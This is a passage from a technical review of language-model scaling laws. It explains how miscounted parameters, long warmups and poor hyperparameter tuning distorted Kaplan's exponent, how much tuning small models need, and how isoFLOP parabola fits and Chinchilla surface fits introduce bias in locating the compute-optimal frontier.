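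The third setting is β₂ in the AdamW optimizer, which scales each update using a running average of recent squared gradients. β₂ controls how far back that average goes. Small batches give noisy gradients, so they need a longer average. At the usual β₂ of 0.95, small batches did badly, and the trend in the best batch size did not hold for small models. Raising β₂ to 0.99 for models up to 149 million parameters restored the trend.

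With these tuned settings, the exponent was 0.497 without any decay. The team tuned every model at 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann's law favours, which could have biased the result towards that law. To check, they estimated what the losses would have been with separate tuning at each ratio. This changed the exponent by less than 0.032 and moved it further from Kaplan's value.

### Miscounted compute and models that were really worse

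Counting the head's compute moves a run along the compute axis without changing the model, so it needs no new training. Warmup, batch size and learning rate change the models themselves, so only they affect distance from the frontier in the sense of excess loss. On RefinedWeb the exponent fell by 0.338 in total, of which counting the head accounts for 0.129, warmup for 0.104 and tuning for 0.105.

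Each correction's share of the change in the exponent can depend on the order of the corrections, but here the order makes little difference. Porian and colleagues also ran the tuned models with the long warmup restored and the head again left out of the compute count, and got an exponent of 0.717, very close to Kaplan's published 0.73. Together, the two faults add 0.220 to the tuned exponent, compared with 0.233 in the original sequence. The batch-size correction of 2020 seems to have worked, and the uncounted head and the long warmup contributed about equally to the error that misled developers.

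Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the best loss by up to 0.5 nats at small budgets but made little difference at the largest budgets. This confirms that the excess loss was concentrated in the small runs. Because the excess shrinks with scale, an exponent fitted to losses that include it would be too steep.

Kaplan's curve of loss against compute nevertheless came out almost right. Long warmups and large batches put the small runs too high on the plot, and leaving the output head out of the compute count put them too far to the left. Because the curve falls, points shifted both up and to the left can stay on it. Porian and colleagues found that the loss curve from Kaplan's settings nearly matches the one from their tuned runs, which they suspect is a coincidence. The same two errors reinforce each other in the exponent for model size, so a scaling law can predict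 the next model's loss quite well and still be a poor guide to how large that model should be.

The usual measures of fit would not have revealed the error either. On RefinedWeb, the line through the first set of optimal sizes had an R² of 0.999, slightly higher than the corrected line's 0.997, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for its exponent was only 0.82 to 0.85.

Porian and colleagues suggest a predictable trend in the loss as a better indicator of locally optimal hyperparameters. They fitted a power law plus a constant to the best loss at each budget, and it extrapolated well for the tuned runs and poorly for all the others. This test can detect bad tuning, but a run can pass it and still be well above the frontier. The tuned runs had no learning-rate decay, and decay lowers the loss substantially, by more as compute grows. For the 108-million-parameter model, a run with decay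 reached 3.44 nats even with the old batch size and learning rate, while the tuned run without decay reached 3.53.

The study's most accurate exponent for model size came from models whose loss was clearly higher than necessary because they were trained without learning-rate decay. Skipping the decay raised the loss of large and small models at the same budget by similar amounts, so the best size was nearly unchanged. However, the losses from those runs were too high to estimate the best achievable loss at each budget.

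### Was it mainly the parameter count?

Pearce and Song (2024) published *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* in the same month as the study by Porian's team and gave a simpler explanation. They attributed the disagreement to the exclusion of embedding parameters combined with the small size of Kaplan's models, and they derived this almost entirely by mathematical analysis.

Their starting point is a formula for total parameters N_T in terms of non-embedding parameters N_E̸:

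N_T = N_E̸ + ω·N_E̸^(1/3)

The cube root appears because embeddings grow with the width, and the rest of the network with its cube. Fitting the model sizes of Hoffmann and colleagues gives ω ≈ 47,500, so embeddings make up half of a model with about 10 million other parameters. Pearce and Song substituted this formula into the Chinchilla loss surface and minimised the loss at each level of non-embedding compute. The resulting curve of best size against compute bends instead of following a power law, and its slope returns to the Chinchilla value only for large models. When they simulated 20 models over Kaplan's range of sizes and fitted a power law, the exponent was 0.74 with the published Chinchilla constants and 0.78 with the later refit.

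They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. Changing the learning-rate method had a smaller effect. Without decay, the exponent was 0.58 when every model used the same learning rate and 0.49 when each used its best rate. With decay, it was 0.46 or 0.49, depending on how many training lengths they used. These results agree with the finding that decay matters little for the split, but they also show that mistuning the learning rate has a real effect.

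The same approach explains much of the gap in the loss exponents. In Kaplan's fit, total loss fell as C^−0.057, while the Chinchilla surface implies an exponent of 0.155 to 0.178 for reducible loss alone. When Pearce and Song fitted Kaplan's formula, which has no constant term, to simulated Chinchilla losses against non-embedding compute, they got 0.066 to 0.069.

The two diagnoses overlap but differ in emphasis. The simulation starts from a loss surface that ignores warmup and batch size, so it can show that miscounting is enough to produce an exponent near 0.73, but it can't detect any other cause. Porian and colleagues measured the other causes directly, using about a thousand times as much compute as the tiny-model experiments, and their decomposition is the stronger evidence that warmup mattered. But their smallest model had 331,000 parameters outside the head and embeddings, while Kaplan's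 had 768, so miscounting may have contributed more to Kaplan's original result than to the reproduction. The original data could settle this but are not public, so *Practical Scaling Laws* substitutes 238 data points from Porian's long-warmup runs.

### What later work has confirmed and qualified

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* supports the counting-error explanation. It reports that the parameter counts behind the Chinchilla analysis can be read in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2 per cent, but that the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter under all three. Adding a constant number of parameters to every model, or subtracting one, changes the fit much more. Shifts of up to about 40 million in either direction gave fitted values of α from 0.20 to 0.48. Leaving parameters out lowers α, which raises the exponent for optimal size, β/(α+β), and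 Kaplan's exponent was too high in the same way.

Other results make the choice of parameter count look less important. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, counting the parameters in six different ways, and every count gave a reasonable law. Hyperparameter tuning mattered more than anything else they varied. However, they judged the laws by how well they described and predicted loss, and Kaplan's miscount did little visible harm to the loss curve. *(Mis)Fitting* found that laws fitted with and without embeddings differ substantially and diverge further at large scale. Lourie and colleagues also found that adding learning-rate decay, which hardly affects the best split, cut the squared error of their extrapolated losses by 98 per cent.

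Using the same learning rate for every run does not always bias the exponent. *(Mis)Fitting* compared tuning the learning rate separately for each run with using a single rate for all. The single rate that was best for its 12-million-parameter models gave a law closer to Hoffmann's than other fixed rates did.

It is also unclear whether the best batch size depends on model size or on the amount of training data. Porian and colleagues fitted it as a function of model size, but all their tuning runs used 20 tokens per parameter, so size and data grew together and the sweep could not separate their effects. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a law in which the best batch size for a given number of tokens does not depend on model size. Either rule would give the same tuned settings along the frontier, but different ones for models far from 20 tokens per parameter.

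The exponent for model size is still hard to measure, even though the causes of the old dispute are known. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) notes that the exponent ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 in the 2025 Gemstones study, depending on fitting choices. That range is wider than the gap between 0.73 and 0.50 that set off the dispute.

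## How much hyperparameter tuning does each model size need?

Porian and colleagues brought the exponent for model size down to about 0.5 only after tuning the hyperparameters for each size, but their sweep does not show how large the search must be. The most direct evidence comes from Lourie and colleagues, who trained about 3,800 small language models with randomly chosen hyperparameters, then checked how many runs they could leave out before the scaling law disappeared.

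### How many configurations reveal the law

The experiment used seven model sizes, each about twice the size of the last, from 4 million to 268 million parameters. At every size the team drew random combinations of seven hyperparameters: the learning rate, batch size, warmup length, weight decay, the two settings that control the optimizer's running averages, and one that affects how the model encodes word positions. The ranges were wide, with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1. The team tried between 826 and 934 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes, 128 at both 67 million and 134 million parameters, and 64 at the largest size. Each model trained on 32 tokens per parameter, and the team also measured what its loss would have been if training had ended at several earlier points.

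They fitted laws to the models of 4 to 34 million parameters, used the next two sizes to guide their choices, and kept the 268-million-parameter models for a final test. With 4 hyperparameter configurations per size, no law was visible. With 16, the best losses were still too erratic for a reliable fit. With 64, the law was clear but predicted the larger models' losses imprecisely, and with 256 its predictions were accurate.

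Other choices mattered less than the number of configurations. Picking the best configuration separately for each token budget, instead of following the run that ended with the lowest loss, halved the squared error on the test models. Learning-rate decay improved the predictions far more, but the scaling law was recognisable even without it, whereas no law was visible with 4 configurations.

The figure of 256 applies to random draws from a very wide space. A researcher who knows roughly where good settings lie can search narrower ranges with fewer runs, as long as those ranges contain the optimum. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues varied only the learning rate and batch size. They trained models with at least 15 combinations of the two for each model size and token budget, then fitted a quadratic surface to the losses to estimate where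 the minimum lay.

### Why small models are harder to tune

Good hyperparameter settings are rarer for small models. Lourie and colleagues found that 7.9 per cent of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Four random runs therefore have a 28 per cent chance of including at least one such configuration at the smaller size and a 73 per cent chance at the larger one. The smaller model needs 16 runs to reach 73 per cent.

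Even a run within that margin may be too far from the frontier for a scaling-law fit. At about four characters per token, 0.1 bits per character is roughly 0.28 nats per token. That is eight times the change in excess loss that shifted the exponent by 0.01 in the earlier example. This helps explain why 16 configurations were too few, even though at least one of them would usually fall within the wider margin.

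Tuning gets easier when parameters and data grow together. The team measured the gap between the best run and the run at the 25th percentile, which is small when many settings work well. The gap barely narrowed when they increased only the parameters in short training runs or only the data for small models, but it nearly closed when they increased either one while the other was already large. A large model trained briefly may therefore still need a careful search if it is included in a fit of the full surface L(N, D).

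The architecture also affects how many runs a search needs. Transformers contain normalization layers, which keep the signals inside the network at a steady scale. The original design placed these layers after each processing block, but most current designs place them before. The original placement was harder to tune at every size. Even after about 500 configurations at both 4 million and 34 million parameters, many runs clustered around a clearly worse loss, and this cluster persisted in larger models. If two architectures get the same number of runs, the one that is easier to tune may end up closer to its own frontier and look better than it is.

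### Testing whether a search has reached the optimum

A longer hyperparameter search might find a lower loss than the best one found so far. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025) proposes a way to judge this from the spread of the search's results.

Near the best settings, the loss surface is approximately a quadratic bowl, because its slope is zero at the lowest point. The loss rises steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. The number of directions in which it curves is the effective number of hyperparameters, γ, which can be much smaller than the number of settings in the search. All the settings with a loss below some level y fill an ellipsoid around the best point, and its volume grows as (y − L_best)^(γ/2). Random search lands inside the ellipsoid with a probability proportional to that volume. Among the runs that land in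 the bowl, the share with a loss below y is therefore

((y − L_best) / (L_edge − L_best))^(γ/2)

where L_best is the lowest achievable loss and L_edge is the loss at which the quadratic stops being a good description. Retraining a model with the same settings but a different random seed gives a slightly different loss, so the full formula adds normally distributed noise. The resulting distribution is called the noisy quadratic.

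To apply the test, a researcher runs a random search and compares the distribution of the lowest losses with the formula. If they match, the search has probably reached the bowl, and the fit estimates L_best and γ. If they don't, the search probably missed the optimum, or the code has a bug.

The 2025 study checked the formula with 1,024 runs in each of three settings. The formula matched the best 44 per cent of runs for training a 33-million-parameter language model, the best 57 per cent for adapting an existing language model to a reasoning task, and the best 34 per cent for training an image classifier. For the image classifier, the team also retrained selected configurations 128 times each. The noise was close to normally distributed for all but the worst configurations, and its spread was constant among the better ones.

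The test has two weaknesses. The researcher chooses L_edge by eye, and the test covers only the settings that were searched. If nobody varied the weight decay, for example, the distribution can still match well even though a better weight decay exists.

The test also needs many runs when the model is small. In their 2026 experiment, Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to only the best 8 per cent of the fully trained 4-million-parameter models, but to the best half of those with 134 million parameters. A search of 16 configurations at the smaller size would put only one or two runs in the region where the formula applies.

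The formula also shows how quickly a search improves. The best of M runs typically lies at the level that a fraction 1/M of runs fall below, so its distance from the optimum shrinks as

L_found − L_best ∝ M^(−2/γ)

Doubling the number of runs halves the gap if γ is 2 and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 1. Lourie and colleagues calculate that a gap that takes 100 runs to reach when γ is 2 takes about 14 when γ is 1 and about 858 when γ is 3. In their experiments, γ fell from about 2 in the smallest models to 1 in larger ones.

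M counts only the runs that fall inside the bowl. At 4 million parameters, about 20 of 256 configurations would fall inside it, and with γ = 2 the average gap would be about 5 per cent of the bowl's depth, L_edge − L_best. At 134 million parameters, 64 of 128 configurations would fall inside it, and with γ = 1 the average gap would be about 0.05 per cent of the depth.

That last figure is too optimistic, because the error rate holds only without noise from random seeds. With noise, the lowest loss among many runs is partly due to luck, and it can even fall below the average loss of the best settings. The fitting procedure also did not allow values of γ below one, so an estimate of one may partly reflect that limit.

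### Keeping the best settings constant as models grow

A 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on a single GPU, so a search of several hundred runs is practical. The same search is much less practical for models hundreds of times larger. One solution is to define the model and its optimizer so that the best hyperparameters stay the same at every size.

Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, maximal update parametrisation (µP), for networks of different widths. Optimizers such as AdamW change each weight by an amount roughly equal to the learning rate, however large the gradient is. A unit in a layer twice as wide adds up twice as many of these changes, which tend to move its output in the same direction, so the output changes by about twice as much at the same learning rate. µP compensates by dividing the learning rate of the hidden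 layers by their width, and it adjusts the initial weights, the attention calculation and the output layer to match. A developer can then tune the base learning rate on a narrow model and reuse it for a wide one.

The original method assumes that only the width changes, but the amount of training data also grows along the compute-optimal frontier. Ajroldi and colleagues found that, at a fixed batch size, the best learning rate falls roughly as D^−0.25 near the middle of their grid, where D is the number of training tokens. Ten times as many tokens would lower the best learning rate by a factor of about 1.8, which a rule based only on width does not correct for.

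Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who were promoting a competing method, object in *Predictable Scale* that µP and its extensions give no guidance on batch size, or on how to adjust the learning rate for different amounts or mixtures of data. Some of these gaps have since narrowed. In 2026, Mlodozeniec and colleagues published a version of µP that covers depth, batch size and training duration as well as width. Qiu and colleagues' results for Muon, SOAP and Shampoo showed that the rules also have to suit the optimizer.

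### Predicting the best settings with power laws

The other solution is to measure how the best settings change with scale. Researchers sweep the learning rate and batch size at several small model sizes and token counts, find the best combination for each, and fit a power law to the results. They then use the formula to choose settings for larger models. This relies on the trend continuing beyond the sweep, and on the larger model using similar data, architecture, optimizer and learning-rate schedule.

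The table compares four such laws, including one from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The last two columns show what each law implies if tokens grow in proportion to parameters, as they do on the frontier when the best token-to-parameter ratio is constant.

| Law | Best learning rate | Best batch size grows as | Learning rate at a fixed token-to-parameter ratio | Batch size at a fixed token-to-parameter ratio |
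|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.319·C^−0.125 | C^0.327 | N^−0.25 | N^0.65 |
| Porian and colleagues | 3.7·N^−0.36 | N^0.703 | N^−0.36 | N^0.70 |
| Li and colleagues (the "Step Law") | 1.79·N^−0.713·D^0.307 | D^0.571 | N^−0.41 | N^0.57 |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 0.371·N^−0.417·D^0.086 | N^0.145·D^0.460 | N^−0.33 | N^0.61 |

The four formulas look very different, but they have fairly similar implications for the frontier. They disagree mainly about the separate effects of model size and data. Their constants also differ. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the formulas give learning rates from about 0.0006 to 0.0021.

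Li and colleagues fitted their Step Law to smaller runs from a collection of 3,700 models, then tested it by training 120 models of 1 billion parameters with different learning rates and batch sizes. The settings the Step Law predicted gave a loss 0.09 per cent above the best of the 120, compared with 0.37 per cent for Porian's law and 0.93 per cent for DeepSeek's. By Qiu and colleagues' conversion, 0.09 per cent of loss corresponds to about 2 per cent of compute, and 0.93 per cent to nearly 20 per cent.

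The comparison somewhat favours the Step Law. The test model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, five times the usual compute-optimal ratio. DeepSeek's law depends only on total compute, so at equal compute it gives the same settings for a small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly. All the test runs also used the Step Law's own schedule, which always ends at the same very low learning rate. Li and colleagues found that the best peak rate appears lower when runs end at a tenth of the peak, as is more common, so laws fitted to such runs would give lower rates.

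Li and colleagues describe their law as universal. It held when they changed the shape of a 430-million-parameter model, when they added Chinese text or large amounts of code to the training data, and in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. They report that in the mixture-of-experts and data experiments, which used relatively few tokens per parameter, Porian's law gave settings so far from reasonable that training became unstable.

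Later studies give less support to the claim of universality. Ajroldi and colleagues found that model size and data affect the optimal learning rate much less than the Step Law predicts, and that model size slightly affects the optimal batch size, which the Step Law leaves out. They fitted their own law to models of up to about 1 billion parameters and tested it on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The predicted learning rates were off by 28 per cent on average and the batch sizes by 10 per cent, compared with the minima of quadratic surfaces fitted to the larger model's losses. They warn that exponents vary substantially between studies and that a law may not transfer to different data or architectures.

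*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a large language model, found that even which text was used to measure the loss strongly affected its fitted law. For a batch of 33 million tokens, the law gave a recommended learning rate of 0.00051. The published formula for Laguna, another model trained with Muon, gave about 0.00032 after a rough correction for its different schedule.

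A law can also be misleading if it is fitted to sweeps that skip learning-rate decay to save compute. Ajroldi and colleagues found that the best learning rate after decay was up to four times the best rate before it. Higher rates add noise to training, which decay then removes. A learning rate tuned on runs without decay may therefore be far too low for runs with it.

How the best learning rate changes with the amount of data also depends on whether a study tunes it alone or together with the batch size. Ajroldi and colleagues found that more data lowered the best learning rate when the batch size was fixed, but slightly raised it when both could change, because longer runs work best with larger batches and larger batches allow higher rates. A formula fitted to one kind of sweep can therefore predict the wrong direction of change for the other. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* gives the number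 of training steps and the batch size separate terms in the loss formula, so developers whose hardware dictates the batch size can derive scaling laws for batch sizes that are not the best.

Hyperparameter laws with different exponents can work about equally well. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) finds that many scaling rules come close to the optimum when learning rate, batch size and momentum (how far the optimizer averages over past gradients) all change together. A better way to check a hyperparameter law is therefore to train a larger model with the predicted settings and with several alternatives, as Li and colleagues did, and measure how much higher the loss is with the predicted settings than with the best alternative.

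### Two cases in which tuning changed the law

A poor learning rate and batch size changed the recommended model size in a study of video diffusion models, which generate video by gradually removing noise. In *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fitted power laws for the best values of both, then used the predicted values for isoFLOP curves at five budgets between 3 × 10^17 and 6 × 10^18 FLOPs. The best model size grew as C^0.41. When they used one fixed, deliberately suboptimal pair of values for every run, it appeared to grow as C^0.52.

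In the two published equations, the fixed settings give smaller optimal models than the tuned settings over the whole measured range. The lines cross near 2 × 10^19 FLOPs, and beyond that the fixed settings give models that are increasingly too large, as Kaplan's law did. At 10^22 FLOPs, the two model sizes differ by almost a factor of two. Yin and colleagues report a smaller saving, 39.9 per cent of the parameters, which matches a comparison using their slightly different formula from the full loss surface.

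Tuning also brought two estimates of the exponent closer together. With fixed settings, the isoFLOP curves gave 0.52 and the fitted loss surface gave 0.36. With tuned settings, they gave 0.41 and 0.43. The surface fitted to the tuned runs then predicted the loss of a 0.72-billion-parameter model, trained with about 100 times the compute of the largest isoFLOP runs, to within 0.15 per cent. All these runs used a constant learning rate, so the best settings might differ if the learning rate decayed.

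In the other case, the scaling law did not appear at all under poor hyperparameter settings. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how much improvement larger models can bring when the amount of text is fixed and compute is unlimited. They trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens, repeating the text for several passes (epochs). With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the 1.4-billion-parameter model had a higher loss than the 600-million-parameter one, probably because it had started to memorise the training text.

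They then tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together for each model size. The best weight decay ranged from 0.8 for the smallest model to 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the customary value. The loss now fell steadily with model size and closely followed

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions of parameters. Four model sizes are thin evidence for a formula with three fitted constants, although the estimated limit varied by no more than 0.02 when the team repeated the runs with different random seeds. The original recipe had already included a tuned learning rate and number of epochs for each size, so leaving the weight decay at its usual value was enough to hide the trend.

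## How is the frontier located, and what errors does the fitting add?

Even when every run is as well tuned as its size and token count allow, researchers have to infer where the frontier lies. They train a few dozen or a few hundred models, and the best size for a given amount of compute probably falls between the sizes they trained. They estimate it from a fitted curve, and the fitting adds its own errors.

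### An isoFLOP study step by step

The usual way to find the best model size is an isoFLOP study, which compares models of different sizes trained with the same compute. Researchers first choose the compute budgets, ideally over a wide range so that an error at one end tilts the final line less. Hoffmann and colleagues used nine budgets covering a factor of 500.

Next they choose the model sizes for each budget. The sizes have to fall on both sides of the optimum, so choosing them requires a guess at where it is. If the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives an optimal size of N = √(C/120). At 10^20 FLOPs that is 913 million parameters, trained on 18 billion tokens. A grid from a quarter of this size to four times this size runs from 228 million parameters trained on 73 billion tokens to 3.7 billion parameters trained on 4.6 billion tokens.

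The third step is to fit a parabola to the final losses at each budget:

L = p·(ln N)² + q·ln N + r

The fitted parabola's lowest point, at ln N = −q/(2p), is the estimate of the best model size for that budget. Researchers then plot ln N_opt against ln C for all the budgets and fit a straight line. Its slope is the exponent for model size, and the slope and intercept together give the best model size at any budget.

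The best model size for a given compute budget is hard to locate because the loss curve is so flat around its minimum. With the published Chinchilla constants, the reducible loss at 10^20 FLOPs is about 0.91 nats, and a model twice the best size ends only 0.02 nats higher. Czech and colleagues measured the scatter in six real isoFLOP experiments and set the noise in some of their simulations between 0.01 and 0.05 to match it. Noise can therefore hide the differences in loss across a narrow range of model sizes, which is a good reason to include models far from the optimum.

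### Why a parabola misses the minimum

Far from the optimum, however, the loss curve is no longer a parabola. Let x be the natural logarithm of a model's size relative to the best size. Expanding the Chinchilla formula at a fixed budget gives

reducible loss / lowest reducible loss = 1 + (αβ/2)·x² + (αβ(β − α)/6)·x³ + …

The cubic term vanishes if α and β are equal. Otherwise, one side of the valley is steeper. With the Chinchilla constants, α is larger than β, so the side with smaller models is steeper. A parabola is symmetric, so the minimum of the best-fitting one is shifted towards the gentler side, where models are too large and trained on too few tokens. For 15 evenly spaced sizes from 1/k to k times the optimum, the shift in ln N is roughly 0.11·(α − β)·(ln k)².

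Czech and colleagues demonstrated this on noiseless simulated losses, using five budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOPs and centring every grid exactly on the true optimum. With α = β = 0.31, the method recovered the law perfectly. With the Chinchilla constants, it still recovered the exponent, but the intercept was off by 0.3 per cent when the grid extended a factor of 2 either side of the best size, and by 4.1 per cent when it extended a factor of 16. The intercept is a logarithm, so the errors in the predicted number of tokens are slightly different. The table gives their figures for those token errors. The last column is a rough estimate of the random error at a single budget of 10^20 FLOPs, for 15 models on the Chinchilla surface with noise of 0.02 nats.

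| Range of sizes | Error in best tokens, Chinchilla surface | Error in best tokens, surface with α three times β | Random error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 times | −0.3% | −1.7% | 14% |
| ±4 times | −1.3% | −6.5% | 7% |
| ±8 times | −2.9% | −13.9% | 5% |
| ±16 times | −5.1% | −23.1% | 3% |

The shift depends on α, β and the grid, but not on compute, so every estimated size is too large by the same factor and the exponent is unaffected.

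This bias does little harm for ordinary text models because the valley is flat. Using 5 per cent too few tokens wastes less than 0.1 per cent of the compute, and even the 23 per cent error in the table wastes only about 2 per cent. Random error is larger than the bias for all but the widest grid, but unlike the bias, it shrinks as researchers add runs and budgets. Some surfaces are lopsided, however. Czech and colleagues list published exponents from many fields, and those for one protein model imply that β is 3.4 times α.

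### Grids in the wrong place

The grids in those simulations were centred on the true optimum, which nobody knows in advance. Czech and colleagues then centred every grid on three times the best number of tokens, using the symmetric surface so that no other bias could interfere. With a range of ±8 times, the method overestimated the best number of tokens by 2.6 per cent. Narrower grids gave larger errors. At ±2 times, the error was about 4 per cent, because all the models lie on one side of the minimum and finding it requires extrapolating the parabola. The exponent was again correct, because the grids were off by the same factor at every budget.

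The fitted exponent changes if the grids drift away from the optimum as compute grows. In another simulation, the grid was centred on the best number of tokens at the lowest budget and on three times the best number at the highest. The parabola's error then grows with compute, which changes the slope of the fitted line. On this noise-free surface, the exponent changes by only about 0.003 for a grid of ±8 times, but the resulting error in model size keeps growing as the line extends to larger budgets. Researchers can easily cause this drift by centring their grids with an earlier scaling law that has the wrong exponent.

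When Czech and colleagues combined drift with the surface on which α is three times β, the predicted token count at 10^24 FLOPs was up to 35 per cent too high. They also see signs of off-centre and drifting grids in the published curves of Hoffmann and colleagues, DeepSeek and Meta.

A reader can check for these faults in a plot of the curves. If a curve is off-centre, its minimum lies near one end of the sampled sizes. Czech and colleagues measured the distance from the minimum to the nearer end and discarded any point on the other side that was more than 2.5 times that distance from the minimum. If a curve is too flat, one cannot tell from the data whether it bends upwards, so Czech and colleagues dropped any budget where the 95 per cent confidence interval for p included zero. If the grid is too wide, the residuals show a pattern, with losses above the parabola at one end and below it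 at the other. Refitting without the outermost sizes then moves the minimum steadily in one direction.

### What went wrong with the Llama 3 curves

Meta used isoFLOP curves to plan the largest of its Llama 3 language models, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs to train. Czech and colleagues read the points off Meta's published figure, repeated the parabola fits, and got the same exponent for tokens as Meta, 0.537. They then fitted the full surface L(N, D) to the same points. At the full training budget, the parabola fits gave an optimal token count about 60 per cent higher than the surface fit did. If the surface fit is right, following the parabolas would waste 6.5 per cent of the compute, worth about $1.4 million (90 per cent confidence interval: $0.4 million to $2.9 million).

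The valley's asymmetry explains very little of this. For Llama 3, β is about 0.97 times α, so the valley is almost symmetric. In a simulation with these exponents and a threefold drift, fitting a parabola wasted only 0.2 per cent of the budget. But when Czech and colleagues removed the off-centre points and the flat curves from the real data, the two methods agreed almost exactly. The disagreement therefore came mainly from which models Meta had trained at each budget, and a parabola can work well on better-placed points. The same filters cut the estimated waste for the Chinchilla data from 37.9 to 12.5 per cent, so they do not always remove the disagreement.

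All these percentages compare one fitted curve with another. Nobody has trained a second Llama 3 at the size the surface predicts is optimal to see whether it would reach a lower loss.

### Fitting the whole surface

A surface fit avoids the parabola by using the formula for the loss directly, but it has to estimate five constants at once. The fitting error has many local minima, so the usual procedure runs an optimizer from thousands of starting points and keeps the best result. In one example from Czech and colleagues, the error was also far more sensitive to α and β than to A and B, with a condition number of 3.5 × 10^11. An optimizer can converge on α and β, then stop because the error is barely falling, while A and B are still wrong.

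Their alternative uses the fact that only α and β make the problem difficult. Once these two have values, N^−α and D^−β are just known numbers for each run, and the formula becomes

L = E + A·(known number) + B·(known number)

With α and β fixed, ordinary linear regression gives the best E, A and B exactly, with a constraint that keeps them from going negative. Czech and colleagues call the method variable projection with non-negative least squares (VPNLS). It solves the regression for each pair of α and β values on a grid, then refines the best pair with a local search. A 32-by-32 grid covers the two constants finely with 1,024 points, while the same number of points spread over all five constants would allow only four values of each. In the example above, the condition number fell to about 11.

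Across 9,216 simulated datasets with noise, an asymmetric surface and drifting grids, the worst error in the exponent for model size was 716 per cent with parabolas, 44 per cent with the original Chinchilla surface fit, and 34 per cent with VPNLS. The two surface methods had about the same typical accuracy. Even on a symmetric surface with perfectly centred grids, the exponents from parabolas had about eight times the variance of those from surface fits. The simulated losses all came from the Chinchilla formula, which favours methods that assume it. A parabola only assumes that the loss curve is smooth near its minimum, so it may hold up better if real losses follow another formula.

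### How Chinchilla's surface fit went wrong

The surface that Hoffmann and colleagues published shows that a fit can fail unnoticed. It implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although their other two methods supported the ratio of 20 they used for Chinchilla. They attributed its smaller recommended models to a slight curvature in the frontier and a fitting method that gave less weight to the small runs.

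Besiroglu and colleagues found a simpler cause when they refitted the surface. The original code averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of summing it, which made the values so small that the optimizer stopped before reaching the best fit. One of Chinchilla's lead authors later confirmed this. When the optimizer was allowed to finish, the surface agreed with the other two methods.

The early stop also explains the strangely narrow confidence intervals. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by refitting the surface to random resamples of the runs. The optimizer barely moved from its starting point in these refits either, so they all gave nearly the same exponent, and the reported interval was 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found a standard error of 0.018, which makes an 80 per cent interval about 50 times as wide. Since uncertainty shrinks with the square root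 of the number of runs, an interval as narrow as the published one would require about 600,000 runs, whereas the original study had fewer than 500.

Rounding β from 0.2849 to the published 0.28 added to the error, raising the data penalty by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. The rounding caused most of the visible mismatch between the published formula and the data, but the unrounded formula still fitted significantly worse than the new one.

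The corrected fit is much less precise for large models. At 10^26 FLOPs and above, it is consistent with best ratios from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. The fit also depends on whether it includes five unusual models, which had very few tokens for their size and losses far above the trend. Besiroglu and colleagues left them out. Adding them back raised β from 0.37 to 0.45 and B from about 2,100 to 12,500 but moved the best ratio only to about 26, so the data determine the recommended split much better than the individual constants.

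### Fits that match equally well

A better optimizer removes only part of the uncertainty, because quite different surfaces can fit the same data almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for such surfaces with an algorithm that divides the possible values of the constants into boxes and calculates a lower limit on the fitting error in each. It discards any box that cannot contain a good enough fit and divides the others further. Unlike a search from a grid of starting points, this method guarantees that the final fit is within a chosen distance of the best one.

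The usual fitting procedure, run from 3,125 starting points on four published sets of runs, gave a fitting error 2 to 180 per cent above the minimum. Other surfaces fitted the data at least as well as the one it returned. When these were extended to 300 times the largest training compute, at 20 tokens per parameter, the most optimistic and most pessimistic surfaces differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for the same loss.

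Part of that range comes from poor optimization, since many other surfaces fit the data as well as one whose error is far above the minimum. But on a simulated dataset, two surfaces within 1 per cent of the lowest possible error still gave predictions that differed by a factor of 75. These are the most extreme surfaces that Mlodozeniec and Frei could find, and a typical one would differ much less. This is a strong reason to publish the range of predictions from good fits along with the best fit's prediction.

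### Errors in the recorded model sizes

Surface fits also depend on the parameter counts used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* found that the reported count for each of the 50 Chinchilla models differed from the result of a standard formula, by 7.4 per cent on average. Counting the attention parameters five times per layer instead of four reproduced 44 of the 50 reported values. The choice of count had little effect on the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, which fell by 0.6 to 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute.

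The study then distorted the counts on purpose to see what would change the conclusion:

| Error in the recorded sizes | Effect on the best ratio of tokens to parameters |
|---|---|
| Every size too high or too low by the same percentage | Changes equally at all budgets |
| The same number of parameters added to every model | Rises with compute |
| The same number of parameters left out of every model | Falls with compute |
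| Differences between small and large models exaggerated | Falls with compute |
| Differences between small and large models understated | Rises with compute |
| Random errors | Somewhat higher and much less certain |

Miscounting parameters by a fixed number changes the slope of the trend, because that number is a much larger share of a small model than of a large one. The embeddings Kaplan left uncounted were also a much larger share of the small models.

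### How the choice of models moves the slope

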